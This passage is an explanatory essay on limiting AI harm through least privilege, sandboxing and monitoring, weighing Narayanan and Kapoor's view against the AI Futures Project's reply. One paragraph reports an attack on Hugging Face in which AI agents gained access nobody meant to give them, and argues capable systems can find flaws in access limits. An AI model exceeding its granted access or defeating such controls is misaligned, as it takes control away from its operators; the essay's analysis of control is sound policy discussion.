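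Engineers already have ways to limit the harm a program can do. They can give it only the permissions its task requires, a principle called least privilege. They can also run it in a sandbox, monitor its actions, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something unusual happens. Stock exchanges, for instance, halt trading after a sudden fall in prices, whether people or programs caused it. Limits on permissions can also reduce the damage from software that doesn't learn, such as CrowdStrike's faulty file.

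Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can make a model safe by controlling what it can do. A request for a persuasive email usually doesn't show whether the user will send it to customers or to fraud victims. The receiving mail system has more information, such as the sender's address and the links in the message, so it is a better place to stop the attack. More generally, they favour making society resilient over trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think restricting access would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if the restrictions failed.

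Their position is persuasive for systems that an organisation runs on its own machines. The organisation can see an agent's permissions and remove some of them without deciding whether the agent counts as general or intelligent. The approach also covers adaptation through notes and inputs, which a rule about changes to a model's weights would miss. If an agent has no password for a payment system, a bad lesson in its memory cannot directly cause a payment.

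In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI, dispute Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will spread slowly through important work. They point to how quickly professionals have taken up chatbots, sometimes without their employers' approval. They also argue that control will not be enough for systems much more intelligent than people unless those systems have goals that people can accept.

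The attack on Hugging Face supports part of this reply, because the agents gained access that nobody had meant to give them. Access limits are software, and a capable system can find flaws in them. Capability and power are therefore less separate than Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires. But the attack also supports their advice, since shared passwords and weak monitoring gave the agents much of their opportunity. As AI systems get better at hacking, strict permissions become more important and harder to enforce.

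Permissions also do little against people who want software to do harm, since nobody who released an adaptive worm would apply least privilege to it. Potential victims could still apply least privilege to their own networks, so that one stolen password opened fewer machines. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws first, but some owners may not install the fixes, as happened with WannaCry.

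Permissions are also a poor guide to harm from social media feeds. A feed can only order posts, and that would pass a security audit. To limit a feed's influence, a regulator would have to consider how many people it reaches and what its owner rewards it for, as well as its permissions.
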